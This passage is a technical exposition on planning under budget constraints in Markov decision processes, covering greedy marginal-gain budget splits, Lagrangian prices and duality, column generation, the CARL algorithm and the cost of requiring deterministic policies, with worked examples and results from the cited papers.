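An error of 4.84 is serious because the true value at that point was 26.61. The mixed method has an error of 0.21 where the true value was 58.77, and it takes less than 3% as long as the exact calculation. The calculation works backwards from the end of the plan, so the five exact steps, done last, cover the first five steps of the plan. They correct most of the error from rough estimates of the distant future.

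A second test used a model with 451,582 states, learned from 10 million recorded events such as emails, search ads and visits to a large advertiser's website. Boutilier and Lu solved it only with aggressive pruning, which left about 12 segments per state. Each step took 1,168 seconds, or about 16 hours for 50 steps.

Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, replaced the table of curves with a neural network that takes the state and the budget as inputs. This extends the idea to problems with continuous states and unknown transition probabilities, such as driving, but loses the guarantee of convergence. In ordinary discounted MDPs, each update of the value function brings any two estimates closer together, so repeated updates converge. Carrara and colleagues prove that the budgeted update lacks this property whenever there are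 at least two actions. Their estimates still converged in the experiments, and they conjecture that this happens when value changes smoothly enough with cost.

### Giving the next unit where it gains most

Once each part has a concave curve, dividing the global budget takes little work. The greedy rule starts with nothing for any part and repeatedly fills the segment with the highest gain per unit, until the budget runs out. In the two-part plan, B saves 3.75 minutes per unit for its first 4 units, and A saves 2 per unit for its first 2 and 1 per unit for the next 2. B comes first, then A:

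| Global budget Δ | Greedy share of A | Greedy share of B | Minutes, greedy split | Minutes, equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 42.5 | 44.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 35 | 38.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 31 | 33.75 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 29 | 29 |

Both splits may use randomised sub-policies here. At Δ = 8 the two coincide because each part has all the budget it can use.

No other fixed split can beat the greedy one. A different split that spends the same total must fill some segment with a lower gain while leaving room in one with a higher gain, and moving budget from the first to the second can only help. Concavity ensures that this move is available. The segments of each part come in order of falling gain, so the best unfilled segment is always the next one in its part. (The gain per unit at which the budget runs out is also the price λ that Lagrangian methods look for.)

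The rule can fail when sub-policies are deterministic. Suppose the planner allocates the budget of 4 in two lots of 2. The first lot would save 4 minutes in A and 3 in B, so it goes to A. The second would save 2 more minutes in A and 3 in B, so it goes to B. This equal split takes 43 minutes, although 35 is possible. The rule misses the better split because it compares only the savings from the next lot, and B's large saving comes only after a small one.

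Execution likelihoods don't change the order, because they reduce a segment's cost and gain by the same factor. If the robot carries out B only half the time, B still comes first, and the greedy rule gives the 23.5-minute plan found earlier.

Boutilier and Lu connect the greedy rule to the multiple-choice knapsack problem, which is to choose exactly one item from each of several classes so that the total value is as high as possible under a weight limit. For the advertiser, each user is a class and the useful budget levels are the items. A level's weight is the money it uses, and its value is the expected value from that user. The problem is hard in general but easy in its relaxed form, which allows fractions of items. Here, a quarter of one budget level and three quarters of another is a lottery between two policies, so the relaxed problem is the one the advertiser wants to solve when the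 bound is on average spending. In the greedy solution, at most one user gets such a mixture, the one being served when the money runs out, and it mixes two neighbouring levels.

The rule assumes a single shared resource. *Capacity-Aware Planning and Scheduling in Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) attributes the same assumption to earlier greedy and convex splits in general. If a robot has limits on both damage and fuel, one segment may save more time per unit of damage and another more per unit of fuel, so it is unclear which should come first.

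### Greedy against uniform

Boutilier and Lu compared the greedy split with a uniform one that gives every user the same amount. Both used the best policy for each user's share, so only the division differed. They placed 1,000 users evenly across the 12 non-terminal states of the small advertising problem and calculated the expected value:

| Total budget | Greedy split | Uniform split | Advantage of greedy |
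|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39,818.6 | 36,997.2 | 7.6% |
| 2,000 | 44,559.5 | 40,311.8 | 10.5% |
| 5,000 | 53,177.7 | 47,142.4 | 12.8% |
| 10,000 | 58,356.8 | 53,773.8 | 8.5% |

The greedy split's advantage over the uniform split comes from differences between users. If all users start in the same state, their curves are identical and the uniform split is optimal. A user who is close to buying may respond to a small amount of advertising, while one with no interest in the product may need a lot. Even so, the uniform split achieves at least 88% of the greedy value in every row. Much of the value requires no advertising money, and a budget of 1 per user yields about two thirds of the value of a budget of 10.

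In the model with 451,582 states, the greedy split was ahead by 6.6% at a total budget of 15 and by 5.4% at 25. Boutilier and Lu describe customers in this model as behaving quite randomly and being only weakly influenced by advertising.

Computing the split itself took 1.47 milliseconds on average in the small problem, so an advertiser can repeat it for many budgets and plot total value against total spending to see where more money stops being worthwhile. The two-part plan also gives such a curve, in which the first 4 units of damage save 15 minutes, the next 2 save 4 minutes, and the last 2 save 2 minutes. This budget-value function is also concave, so a planner could treat the whole plan as one part of a larger plan.

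### What a fixed split cannot do

The greedy rule finds the best fixed split, which is all Boutilier and Lu claim for it. After the split, each user's policy doesn't depend on what happens to the others, so if one user loses interest early, the money saved doesn't reach anyone else. Boutilier and Lu expect the loss from fixing the split to be small when there are many users or when each user's spending varies little.

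How much a planner loses by fixing the split in advance depends on the kind of bound. Suppose A has only one sub-policy, which does 4 units of damage half the time and none the other half. B follows with its usual choices, and Δ is 4. Under a soft bound, A uses 2 units on average and leaves 2 for B, which chooses between its 30-minute and 15-minute sub-policies with equal probability and averages 22.5 minutes. A planner who waits to see what A has done can let B use the fast sub-policy exactly when A did no damage. B still averages 22.5 minutes, but the damage is more predictable, since every run does 4 units, whereas under the fixed split one run in four does 8.

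Under a hard bound, waiting makes a difference. The fixed split has to reserve all 4 units for A in case A needs them, so B takes 30 minutes every time. The planner who waits still gets 22.5 minutes.

Under a soft bound, independent agents in general lose nothing by ignoring one another. If a joint plan lets agents react to one another, each agent can still reproduce its own occupation measure from that plan with a randomised policy that ignores the others. Boutilier and Lu's caveat therefore matters mainly when actual spending must stay within the bound, which is also why they tested redividing the remaining money during execution.

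De Nijs and Stuckey proved that finding the best way to react under global constraints that must always hold is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This is true even if the agents are otherwise independent and each action either uses a resource or doesn't.

Work on budget-dependent values began with hard bounds. In *Solving Very Large Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Meuleau, Hauskrecht, Boutilier and colleagues (1998) handled thousands of tasks by solving each as a separate MDP and combining the solutions. As de Nijs and colleagues describe the method, the planner first computes a table of each task's value for every state, time step and number *m* of resource units left. An action that uses *a* units leaves *m* − *a*, whatever the outcome. Unlike in a budgeted MDP, no outcome can receive more than is left,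 so no run can overspend.

During execution, the planner assigns budget units one at a time, each to the task whose value rises most with one more unit. De Nijs and colleagues note that this worked well in a simple domain but comes with no guarantee. Tables for hard budgets need not be concave. In the two-part plan, for example, A and B both improve only at 2 units of damage, so neither gains from a single unit and the rule cannot choose between them.

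The simplest way to make a policy depend on its budget is still to subtract what the agent has actually spent. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) applies this method to text-based agents. The agent reads its remaining budget in its input text after each turn, and it trains with many different starting budgets.

### Maintaining a building with a thousand components

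Splitting by marginal gain has since spread from advertising to maintenance, where planners often don't know the state of what they maintain. A building manager, for example, can't tell how worn a boiler is without paying for an inspection. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models such cases. The agent sees only indirect or occasional evidence of the state, so it must act on a probability distribution over possible states.

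In *Welfare Maximization Algorithm for Solving Budget-Constrained Multi-Component POMDPs*, Vora, Grussing and colleagues (2023) gave each component its own POMDP, in which the actions were to do nothing, inspect or replace. They estimated how long each component would keep working at several budgets, then chose the split of the shared budget with the highest total working time across all components.

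Vora and colleagues could prove that the value curve is concave only for a component that wears at a constant, known rate and whose condition is always visible. The curve is concave in that case because the best plan is to replace the component just before it fails, so each replacement adds one full lifetime until the end of the planning period cuts the last one short. For components with random wear and hidden condition, they relied on the curves looking concave in their simulations.

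The test building had 20 components and a planning period of up to 100 years. With their split, the components' survival times totaled 1,510 years, compared with 1,355 for a rule that set each share in proportion to replacement cost divided by expected lifetime. Half the components survived the full 100 years under both splits, so the whole difference came from the other ten. Finding the split took about half a second once the curves were known. Estimating the curves took longer, because each point required solving a POMDP.

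*Solving Truly Massive Budgeted Monotonic POMDPs with Oracle-Guided Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Vora, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both the missing proof and the slow curves. It proves that survival time is concave in the budget for components with random wear and hidden condition, provided the budget is soft. The proof is the coin-toss argument, which doesn't depend on wear or repair, so it would apply to any POMDP with a bound on average cost.

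The budget in their maintenance problem is hard, however, and they acknowledge that the curve for a hard budget need not be concave. If a repair costs 300 units, a budget of 299 buys no repair at all. They therefore use the soft curve as an upper limit on the hard one and show that, over H steps, the two differ by at most H times the probability that the best soft policy overspends. If that policy spends on average an amount D less than the budget, this probability is at most

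exp( −2D² / (H c²) ),

where c is the cost of the most expensive action. For cheap components this can be informative. For a component with a 500-unit repair and a horizon of 100 steps, leaving 500 units unspent guarantees only that the probability is below 98%. Simulations of six components were more encouraging than the formula, and overspending almost disappeared once average spending fell below the budget.

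Vora and colleagues assume that each curve has the same general shape, so that they don't have to solve every component at every budget. Survival time starts at its value with no budget and rises towards the 100-step maximum along an exponential curve, steeply at first and then more slowly. The only unknown is the rate of the rise, which a random forest predicts from the component's wear pattern and its repair and inspection costs. They trained the random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 800 components, with survival times measured at 11 budgets each. A standard solver then divides the budget among the components, and a separate policy for each component decides when to inspect and repair it.

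One test of this method divided a budget of 500,000 units among a building's 1,000 components over 100 steps. Treated as one problem, the building would have roughly 10²⁰⁰⁰ states. The learned split gave a total survival time of 22,009.5 steps, 34% more than the 16,445.4 steps from the rule based on replacement cost and lifetime. Both splits used the same kind of policy for each component. Predicting the curves and dividing the budget took under three seconds on a laptop, while preparing the individual policies took almost six hours.

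Comparing the new method with the 2023 method was practical only for small buildings. With 5 components, the two achieved almost the same survival time (267.5 steps for the new method and 268.1 for the 2023 method), but the new method was 67 times faster. With 10 components, the results were again nearly equal, and the new method was 33 times faster.

The 34% improvement is over a rule of thumb that may be worse than an equal split. In a smaller test with six components and a budget of 6,000, Vora and colleagues did include an equal split, along with several other shapes for the curves:

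| Basis of the split | Total survival time, curves fitted to the full range of budgets | Total survival time, curves fitted only to small budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential curves | 303.4 | 343.8 |
| Straight segments between measured points | 317.8 | 228.1 |
| Logarithmic curves | 224.3 | 332.3 |
| Equal split | 279.2 | 316.4 |

The last column is from a test with a larger total budget of 8,000, so its figures are comparable only with one another. The split based on exponential curves beat an equal split by about 9% in both tests. Straight segments, the form that Boutilier and Lu's exact solutions take, did best when the measurements covered the whole range. When the measurements covered only budgets up to 1,500, the fitted curves were flat beyond that point, so giving a component more added no predicted value, and the result was far worse than an equal split. Logarithmic curves are concave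 too, but they did worse than an equal split in the first test. Concavity lets the solver find the best split for the fitted curves, but if those curves are wrong, an equal split can do better.

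## One price on the shared cost: Lagrangian decomposition

Splitting a budget by marginal gain requires a budget-value function for each part, and those functions can be slow to compute or wrong. Lagrangian methods avoid them by setting one price on damage, in minutes per unit, rather than giving each part a share of the budget. The planner then solves each part separately, minimizing its time plus the price times its damage. The total damage exceeds the budget if the price is too low, and the plan is slower than necessary if it is too high. With a single budget, the planner has to find only one price, however many parts the plan has.

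### Charging for damage instead of limiting it

Let T(π) be the expected time of a plan π and D(π) its expected damage. The planner wants the smallest T(π) with D(π) ≤ Δ. The Lagrangian replaces this bound with a charge at a price λ ≥ 0:

T(π) + λ (D(π) − Δ).

A plan incurs a penalty of λ minutes for each unit over the budget and receives a credit of λ minutes for each unit under it. The price λ is also called the Lagrange multiplier.

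For a plan with parts A and B, time and damage are both sums, so the expression becomes

[ T(A) + λ D(A) ] + [ T(B) + λ D(B) ] − λΔ.

The last term is the same for every plan, and each bracket involves only one part, so the planner can minimise the brackets separately. Each minimisation is an unconstrained MDP with action cost C₀(s, a) + λC₁(s, a), so Bellman's equation applies again.

The price gives a planner working on a single room of the burning building a way to weigh damage against time, which it otherwise lacks. A step beside a hazardous square does 3.75 units of damage on average. At a price of 2 minutes per unit, that damage counts as 7.5 minutes, so the robot should take the step only if it saves more than 7.5 minutes.

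A price is also easier to pass on than a budget share. B's planner doesn't need B's execution likelihood, because the likelihood scales B's time and damage equally and so doesn't change which sub-policy is best. (The likelihood still affects which price is right, because it affects the total damage.) B's planner also doesn't need A's end state, since the priced problem is an ordinary MDP. A's planner still needs the value of each exit, with later damage included at the same price.

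### Every price gives a lower bound

Let F(λ) be the smallest value of the Lagrangian over all plans. Whatever the price, F(λ) is never more than the time of the best plan within the budget. This is called weak duality, and the proof is short. If π stays within the budget, D(π) − Δ is zero or negative, so the charge can't raise its total:

T(π) + λ (D(π) − Δ) ≤ T(π).

F(λ) is a minimum over all plans, including those that exceed the budget, so it can't be more than the left-hand side. F(λ) is therefore at most T(π) for every plan within the budget, including the best one.

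For the two-part plan, the bounds at four prices are:

| Price λ | Cheapest for A | Cheapest for B | Total damage | F(λ) for Δ = 4 | F(λ) for Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 minutes | 15 minutes | 8 | 29 | 29 |
| 1.5 | 16 minutes | 15 minutes | 6 | 34 | 35.5 |
| 3 | 20 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 | 35 | 38 |
| 5 | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 0 | 30 | 35 |

At a price of 3, the plan that minimizes time plus price times damage does exactly 4 units of damage and takes 35 minutes. For Δ = 4 the bound is also 35, so no plan within the budget can be faster, and there is no need to compare this one with the other combinations. Any price between 2 and 3.75 gives the same plan and bound, because A's first units of damage save only 2 minutes each, which is less than the price, while B's save 3.75 minutes each, which is more.

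Even a poor price is useful for checking a plan. The equal split with deterministic sub-policies takes 43 minutes, and a price of 1.5 shows that no plan within the budget can take less than 34. The equal split is therefore at most 9 minutes slower than the best plan. (The true difference is 8.)

### Why the best price leaves no gap

For Δ = 3, no price in the table gives a plan that uses exactly the whole budget. At a price of 3 the plan does 4 units of damage, and at 5 it does none. The plan switches at 3.75, where B's 15-minute and 30-minute sub-policies have the same priced cost, and F(3.75) = 38.75. If B uses the 15-minute sub-policy with probability 3/4 and the 30-minute one with probability 1/4, it averages 3 units of damage and 18.75 minutes. Adding A's 20 minutes gives 38.75, which equals the bound, so this mixture is optimal.

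When policies may be randomised, some price always gives a bound equal to the optimum. Let T*(b) be the best expected time of the whole plan with a budget of b. As the coin-toss argument showed, each additional unit of budget saves no more time than the one before. A curve of this shape has a straight line through any interior point that never rises above the curve. Take such a line at Δ and let λ* be the rate at which it falls. Then, for every b,

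T*(b) ≥ T*(Δ) − λ* (b − Δ), and so T*(b) + λ* (b − Δ) ≥ T*(Δ).

A plan that does b units of damage takes at least T*(b) minutes, so its Lagrangian at λ* is at least T*(Δ). Since this holds for every plan, F(λ*) ≥ T*(Δ). Weak duality gives F(λ*) ≤ T*(Δ), so the two are equal, which is called strong duality. Strong duality can fail for deterministic policies, whose curve has steps. For Δ = 3, the best deterministic plan takes 46 minutes, but no price gives a lower bound above 38.75 minutes.

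Chen, Dong and Wang (2021), in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, explain strong duality in another way. If the planner may choose a whole policy at random at the start, expected time and damage are linear in the probabilities of choosing each policy. The Lagrangian is also linear in the price, so the minimax theorem lets us swap the order of minimising over plans and maximising over prices. Strong duality holds with finitely many states and actions, but infinite state spaces require further conditions, such as costs that are bounded below.

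The best price is also the rate at which a larger budget would save time. Raising Δ from 3 to 4 saves 3.75 minutes, but raising it from 4 to 5 saves only 2. The curve has a corner at Δ = 4, so a range of prices works there. If the fastest plan already stays below the budget, a larger budget saves no time and the best price is zero.

All parts therefore trade time for damage at the same rate, since otherwise moving budget between them would speed up the plan. If the curves are smooth, the last unit of budget each part spends saves exactly λ* minutes. If they have corners, the price lies between the time saved by the last unit spent and the time the next unit would save, as 3 lies between B's 3.75 and A's 2.

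If some plan stays strictly below the budget, we can also bound the best price, λ*, in advance. At that price, the plan's Lagrangian is at least the optimum. Chen and colleagues use this to show that λ* is at most the difference between the plan's time and any lower bound on the optimum, divided by the budget the plan leaves unspent. In the example with Δ = 4, the harmless plan takes 50 minutes and leaves 4 units unspent, and no plan takes less than 29 minutes, so λ* is at most (50 − 29) ÷ 4 = 5.25.

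### The right price can still give the wrong total

Suppose a plan has ten copies of part B and a damage budget of 20. At the best price, 3.75, the fast and slow sub-policies tie. If every copy's planner breaks the tie in favour of the fast sub-policy, the plan does 40 units of damage, twice the budget. If they all favour the slow one, the plan does no damage and leaves the whole budget unused. The best plan uses the fast sub-policy in five copies and the slow one in the other five, but the price doesn't determine which copies get which.

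After finding the price, the planner therefore has to choose among the tied policies so that their total damage fits the budget. As with the greedy split, with a single budget at most one part needs to randomize. If the ten copies had a budget of 22, five would use the fast policy, four would use the slow one, and one would toss a coin to choose between them.

Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026), in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, minimise the average cost of the runs that reach the goal, subject to a lower limit on the probability of reaching it. Because this average is a ratio, a price on failure alone doesn't turn the problem into an ordinary MDP. They therefore combine the price with Dinkelbach's method, which replaces the ratio with a sequence of differences. The optimum is again a mixture of at most two deterministic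 policies, although these depend on the cost incurred so far.

### Raising and lowering the price

The simplest way to find the price is to raise it when the plan does too much damage and lower it when the plan does too little. Each deterministic plan contributes a straight line T(π) + λ(D(π) − Δ), and F(λ) is the lowest of these lines at each price. It is therefore a concave curve made of straight pieces. The slope at the current price is D(π) − Δ, the amount by which the cheapest plan overspends. Where two pieces meet there is no single slope, and the slope of either piece counts as a subgradient. The subgradient method moves the price in that direction:

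new λ = max( 0, λ + η (D(π) − Δ) ), where η is the step size.

For Δ = 3 and η = ½, the price starts at 0, where the lowest-cost plan does 8 units of damage, so the price rises by ½ × 5 to 2.5. At prices of 2.5, 3 and 3.5, the plan does 4 units, so the price rises by ½ each time until it reaches 4. At 4 the plan does no damage, so the price falls by 1.5 to 2.5. This cycle repeats forever, so the price never settles at 3.75 and the method never produces a plan that does 3 units of damage.

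The average of the plans over one cycle is the optimal mixture. Three plans each do 4 units of damage in 35 minutes and one does none in 50 minutes, which averages to 3 units and 38.75 minutes. The average damage equals the budget because the rises and falls in price cancel out over the cycle. The average time is optimal here because both kinds of plan minimize time plus price times damage at a price of 3.75, but a fixed step size generally leaves a small error.

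Shrinking the steps removes this error. Chen and colleagues use steps in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of the round. They also avoid solving every MDP again after each change of price, as earlier methods did. Instead they make one adjustment to the policy per round:

new π(a | s) is proportional to π(a | s) × exp( −η Q(s, a) ).

Here Q(s, a) is the priced cost of taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. Actions with a low priced cost gradually become more likely. After m rounds, the averaged policy's error in the primary cost and its excess over the limits are both on the order of log(m)/√m, which matches the rate with full solutions except for the logarithm. Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes more than a hundred times as many rounds. Chen and colleagues think a rate better than 1/√m is unlikely, because the curve of bounds may be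 piecewise linear and need not curve towards its peak.

Their guarantee applies only to the average, and in some known examples the unaveraged policies never converge. The average has to be taken over occupation measures, not action probabilities. Suppose that under one plan the robot always enters a smoky corridor and runs through it, while under another it avoids the corridor but would walk if it were there. If the robot tosses a coin at the start to choose a plan, it never walks in the corridor. If the action probabilities in each state are averaged instead, the robot enters the corridor half the time and walks on half of those occasions. Averaging the occupation measures and converting the result back to a policy gives the same expected costs as the coin toss.

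If each part's initial policy doesn't depend on the other parts, neither does any later policy, because the priced cost is then a sum over parts and the exponential of a sum is a product. The work per round grows only linearly with the number of parts. Simulation can supply Q and the expected damage, so the method doesn't require known transition probabilities. Reinforcement learning uses similar price updates.

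### A master program that mixes policies

Column generation finds the price and the mixture together. Yost and Washburn (2000), in *The LP/POMDP Marriage*, developed it for planning with many objects that share limited resources. For a plan with a time to minimise, the steps are:

1. Start with at least one known sub-policy for each part, and calculate its expected time and damage.
2. Solve a small linear program, the master program, which chooses probabilities for the known sub-policies so that the expected time is as low as possible within the budget. Its solution also gives a price λ, the time that one more unit of budget would save in this restricted problem.
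3. Solve each part's ordinary MDP at this price.
4. If a part's new sub-policy has a lower priced cost than its current mixture, add it to the master program and return to step 2. If no part has one, stop.

The master program always gives a plan that meets the budget on average, so its time is an upper bound on the optimum, and step 3 gives the lower bound F(λ). For the two-part plan with Δ = 6, starting from the two harmless sub-policies, the method takes three rounds:

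| Round | Minutes in the master program | Price | Sub-policies added | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | A's 14-minute one, B's 15-minute one | 29 |
| 2 | 32 | 1.5 | A's 16-minute one | 31 |
| 3 | 31 | 2 | none | 31 |

The price in round 1 is zero because the known sub-policies do no damage, so more budget wouldn't help. In round 2, A mixes its 20-minute and 14-minute sub-policies because the master program doesn't yet contain the 16-minute one. B's 27-minute sub-policy never enters the master program because no price makes it B's best choice.

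Real problems have too many policies to list. Yost and Washburn planned air strikes in which sensors sometimes misreport whether a target still works, so each type of target has its own POMDP. With one kind of strike and one kind of sensor, a single target has 3 possible policies over one stage, 15 over two stages and about 4.3 billion over five. Their test problem had nine stages, 65 types of target, 9 types of aircraft, 42 weapons and 10 sensors. The algorithm came within 0.1% of the optimum after adding 2,802 policies to an initial 2,214.

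On a 333 MHz computer, the gap between the bounds fell to 5% in 38 seconds, to 1% in 80 seconds and to 0.1% in 188 seconds. Closing it completely took 652 seconds and improved the plan by only 0.006%. Solving the POMDPs exactly from the start took 2,028 seconds to reach the 0.1% gap, and much of that computation was wasted because the early prices change so quickly.

Aircraft and sensors had separate limits in each stage, so each stage had its own prices. The price of a strike was higher in early stages than in late ones, even though the limits were the same in every stage. Valuable targets may need several rounds of strikes and inspections, so work on them has to start at once. The policies for less valuable targets often waited a stage or two for the price to fall. The separate prices produced this priority without anyone programming it, which a single price for all stages couldn't have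 done.

When the states are visible, column generation has the same worst-case complexity as the single linear program over all the agents' occupation measures. De Nijs and colleagues still expect it to handle much larger problems in practice, because the agents' MDPs can be solved in parallel and dynamic programming exploits the order of the time steps. Identical targets reduce the work further, because Yost and Washburn's method needs only one POMDP for each class of targets, whether the class contains five or five hundred.

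### CARL: searching for the price with fast planners

Column generation uses linear programming to find the mixture, and i-dual uses it to solve the whole problem. CARL, which Schmalz and Trevizan introduced in 2025, does most of its computation with heuristic search, which is usually faster than linear programming for problems without constraints. It has three stages.

**Finding the price.** CARL starts with a low price and a high one and solves the ordinary SSP at each. Each solution gives a straight line on the graph of F(λ). The next price to try is the one where the lines cross, and the new solution replaces one of the two ends. For the two-part plan with Δ = 3 and a highest price of 10, the search goes as follows:

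| Price tried | Cheapest plan | Its line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 minutes, 8 damage | 29 + 5λ |
| 10 | 50 minutes, 0 damage | 50 − 3λ |
| 2.625 | 35 minutes, 4 damage | 35 + λ |
| 3.75 | a tie between the last two | both equal 38.75 |

The first two lines cross at 2.625. The third line crosses the second at 3.75, where no plan lies below them, so the search stops. This method needs no step size and does not cycle. CARL also keeps a separate running total for each cost while it plans, which gives it the slope of each line without extra computation. It reuses the values from the previous price because a small change in price often leaves the best policy unchanged.

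A normal SSP solver stops once it has one optimal policy, and its values for states outside that policy can be badly wrong. To find every policy that ties for the lowest priced cost, CARL continues until its values are accurate for all of them.

Finally, CARL decides how to mix the tied actions by solving one system of linear equations and inequalities for the occupation measure. The system excludes all other actions and requires the policy to use the whole budget for every secondary cost with a positive price.

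With several secondary costs, CARL adjusts one price at a time, which can fail. Schmalz and Trevizan give an example with three actions and a limit of 1 on each of two secondary costs. The first action has a primary cost of 10 and adds 1 to each secondary cost. The other two have a primary cost of 1, but each adds 11 to one secondary cost and nothing to the other. With both prices at zero, the bound is 1. Raising either price alone lowers the bound, because the action that adds only to the other secondary cost becomes the cheapest. Raising both prices to 2 gives a bound of 10, which is the true optimum. CARL can detect this failure because the policy it recovers costs more than the bound, and it then switches to the slower subgradient method.

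Schmalz and Trevizan tested CARL on 1,290 instances from existing benchmarks, with a limit of half an hour each. It solved 1,264, compared with 808 for the earlier methods based on occupation measures, i-dual and its successor i²-dual. Where every method solved every instance, CARL was ten times as fast on average as the strongest of the others. It solved an average of only 6.7 SSPs per instance to find the price.

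All 26 failures were in elevator scheduling, where each passenger has limits on waiting time and travel time. With one elevator, CARL solved 106 of 120 instances and i-dual solved all 120. CARL was also slower on a printing problem with a tight limit on component failures. In one version it took about 600 seconds, while i²-dual took 65 because its estimates, unlike CARL's, take the limits into account. When the limit was looser, CARL solved every instance and i²-dual solved few or none.

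These benchmarks suit a search over prices. Most have one or two secondary costs, and optimal solutions had an average of only 0.62 prices above zero. In a driving problem with many secondary costs, the best prices were nearly always all zero, which is CARL's first guess. Schmalz and Trevizan acknowledge that adjusting one price at a time may not scale to many constraints. They tested CARL on single SSPs, not on plans already divided into parts, where each priced SSP would split further into one problem per part.

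More recent work speeds up how CARL solves SSPs but leaves the search for the price unchanged. Schmalz and Trevizan introduced the solver it uses, CG-iLAO*, in *Efficient Constraint Generation for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2024). In the linear program for an ordinary SSP, every action adds a constraint on the value of its state. CG-iLAO* starts with few actions and adds another only when its constraint might be violated, meaning the action might lower the cost. In an extended version with the same title (2026), they report that CG-iLAO* considers only 40% of the actions that its predecessor iLAO* does on many problems, and as few as 1% on some. It is 2.8 times as fast as iLAO* on average.

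### When the limit applies at every step

Strong duality depends on the limit being an average. In some weakly coupled MDPs, the limit must hold at every step of every run, as when a station has a fixed number of charging points. A planner can still put a price on this limit, and the problem still separates into one MDP per part. But the priced problem only requires the limit to hold on average, so even the best price may give a bound that no plan that meets the limit at every step can reach. Chen and colleagues credit Adelman and Mersereau (2008) with showing that the cost of this relaxed problem is a lower bound on the cost of the original one.

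Suppose two machines each break down independently with probability 1/2 every day. A breakdown costs 10 unless someone repairs it the same day, and the only repairer can fix one machine a day. On average one machine breaks down per day, so the relaxed problem, which limits only the average number of repairs, has zero cost. But on one day in four both machines break down and one goes unrepaired, so the true cost is 2.5 a day. No price λ per repair gives a lower bound above zero. If λ is at most 10, it is worth repairing every breakdown, which costs λ a day on average. Subtracting λ for the one repair allowed each day gives a bound of zero. Higher prices make the bound negative.

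The gap matters less when there are many parts, because their demands partly even out. With 100 such machines and 50 repairers, the bound is still zero and the true cost is about 20 a day, or 0.2 per machine, compared with 1.25 per machine when there are two. Yost and Washburn observed something similar in their air-strike problem, where they replanned after every stage to turn the averaged solution into plans that never exceeded a limit. In 180 simulations, these plans came on average within 5% of the averaged solution's value.

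A bound can speed up learning even when the policy behind it isn't usable. *Weakly Coupled Deep Q-Networks* (El Shar and Jiang, 2023) trains one neural network to estimate the priced value of each part's actions at several fixed prices. For each price, the algorithm adds the parts' values to the value of the shared limit. Because the problems maximise rewards, each sum is an upper bound on the true value of a joint action, and the algorithm uses the lowest sum as its bound. A second network learns the value of joint actions directly, and the algorithm corrects this network when its estimates exceed the bound. In tests on car charging, inventory and advertising, with up to ten parts and 59,049 joint actions, the method learned faster than standard deep Q-learning.

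Another approach turns the prices into a ranking. In a restless bandit problem, each part has two actions, active and passive, and only a fixed number of parts may be active at each step. The parts are called restless because they keep changing state while passive. Peter Whittle proposed calculating the price at which the two actions are equally good in each part's current state. The planner then activates the parts with the highest prices, which are called Whittle indices. This rule never exceeds the limit, and under certain conditions it becomes optimal as the number of parts grows. El Shar and Jiang note that these conditions are difficult to verify. One of them, indexability, requires that a part better left passive at one price also be better left passive at every higher price.

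The index is harder to use when there are more than two actions and the states are hidden. Meshram and Kaza (2025) study such a case in *Lagrangian Relaxation for Multi-Action Partially Observable Restless Bandits*. Health workers choose among several levels of intervention for each patient, see only signs of the patient's health, and have a fixed budget in every round. Meshram and Kaza return to a single price, which separates the problem into one POMDP per patient. Their algorithm updates the value estimates quickly and the price slowly, so that the estimates can adjust to each price.

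Solving these POMDPs exactly is impractical, so Meshram and Kaza use point-based value iteration, an approximation that updates values only at a sample of beliefs about the patient's state. Any price gives a valid upper bound if the value of each part is exact. But point-based methods generally underestimate values, so the sum of the estimates can fall below the true optimum. Yost and Washburn avoided this problem by using a POMDP solver that provides an upper bound on each value even when it stops early.

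## Searching over splits when policies must be deterministic

With a single budget, the optimal solution often has one part choose its sub-policy at random, and some planners can't accept that. Schmalz and Trevizan give several reasons in *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2024). Agents in a team struggle to coordinate when the others act at random. Aviation rules may forbid random decisions, and in medicine such decisions raise ethical problems. Random decisions also make a system harder to explain and hold accountable.

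In their example, a traveller wants to spend as little money as possible, using at most 5 units of fuel and 5 of time:

| | Money | Fuel | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Medium | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fast | 5 | 9 | 2 |

The best randomised policy goes slowly with probability 0.6 and fast with probability 0.4. On average it costs 2.6 in money and uses 4.2 units of fuel and 5 of time, so it meets both limits. But no actual trip does, because the slow trip takes too long and the fast one burns too much fuel. Going at medium speed meets both limits every time, and many people would choose it even though it costs 7. (When actions have random outcomes, a deterministic policy can still exceed a limit on some runs.)

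### What it costs to rule out the coin

In the two-part plan with Δ = 3, the best deterministic plan takes 46 minutes and the best Lagrange multiplier gives a lower bound of 38.75, so the duality gap is 7.25 minutes. A randomised plan achieves the bound exactly, so the gap is also the time lost by requiring a deterministic plan. The gap depends heavily on the budget. At Δ = 4 there is no gap, because B's fast sub-policy uses the budget exactly. Just below 4 the gap is almost 11 minutes, because that sub-policy just exceeds the budget.

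The problem also becomes much harder to solve. Suppose each part of a plan has a fast sub-policy that does damage and a slow one that does none. Choosing which parts should be fast is then a knapsack problem without the fractions that made the greedy split easy. Thirty parts already give about a billion combinations. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and nobody knows such an algorithm.

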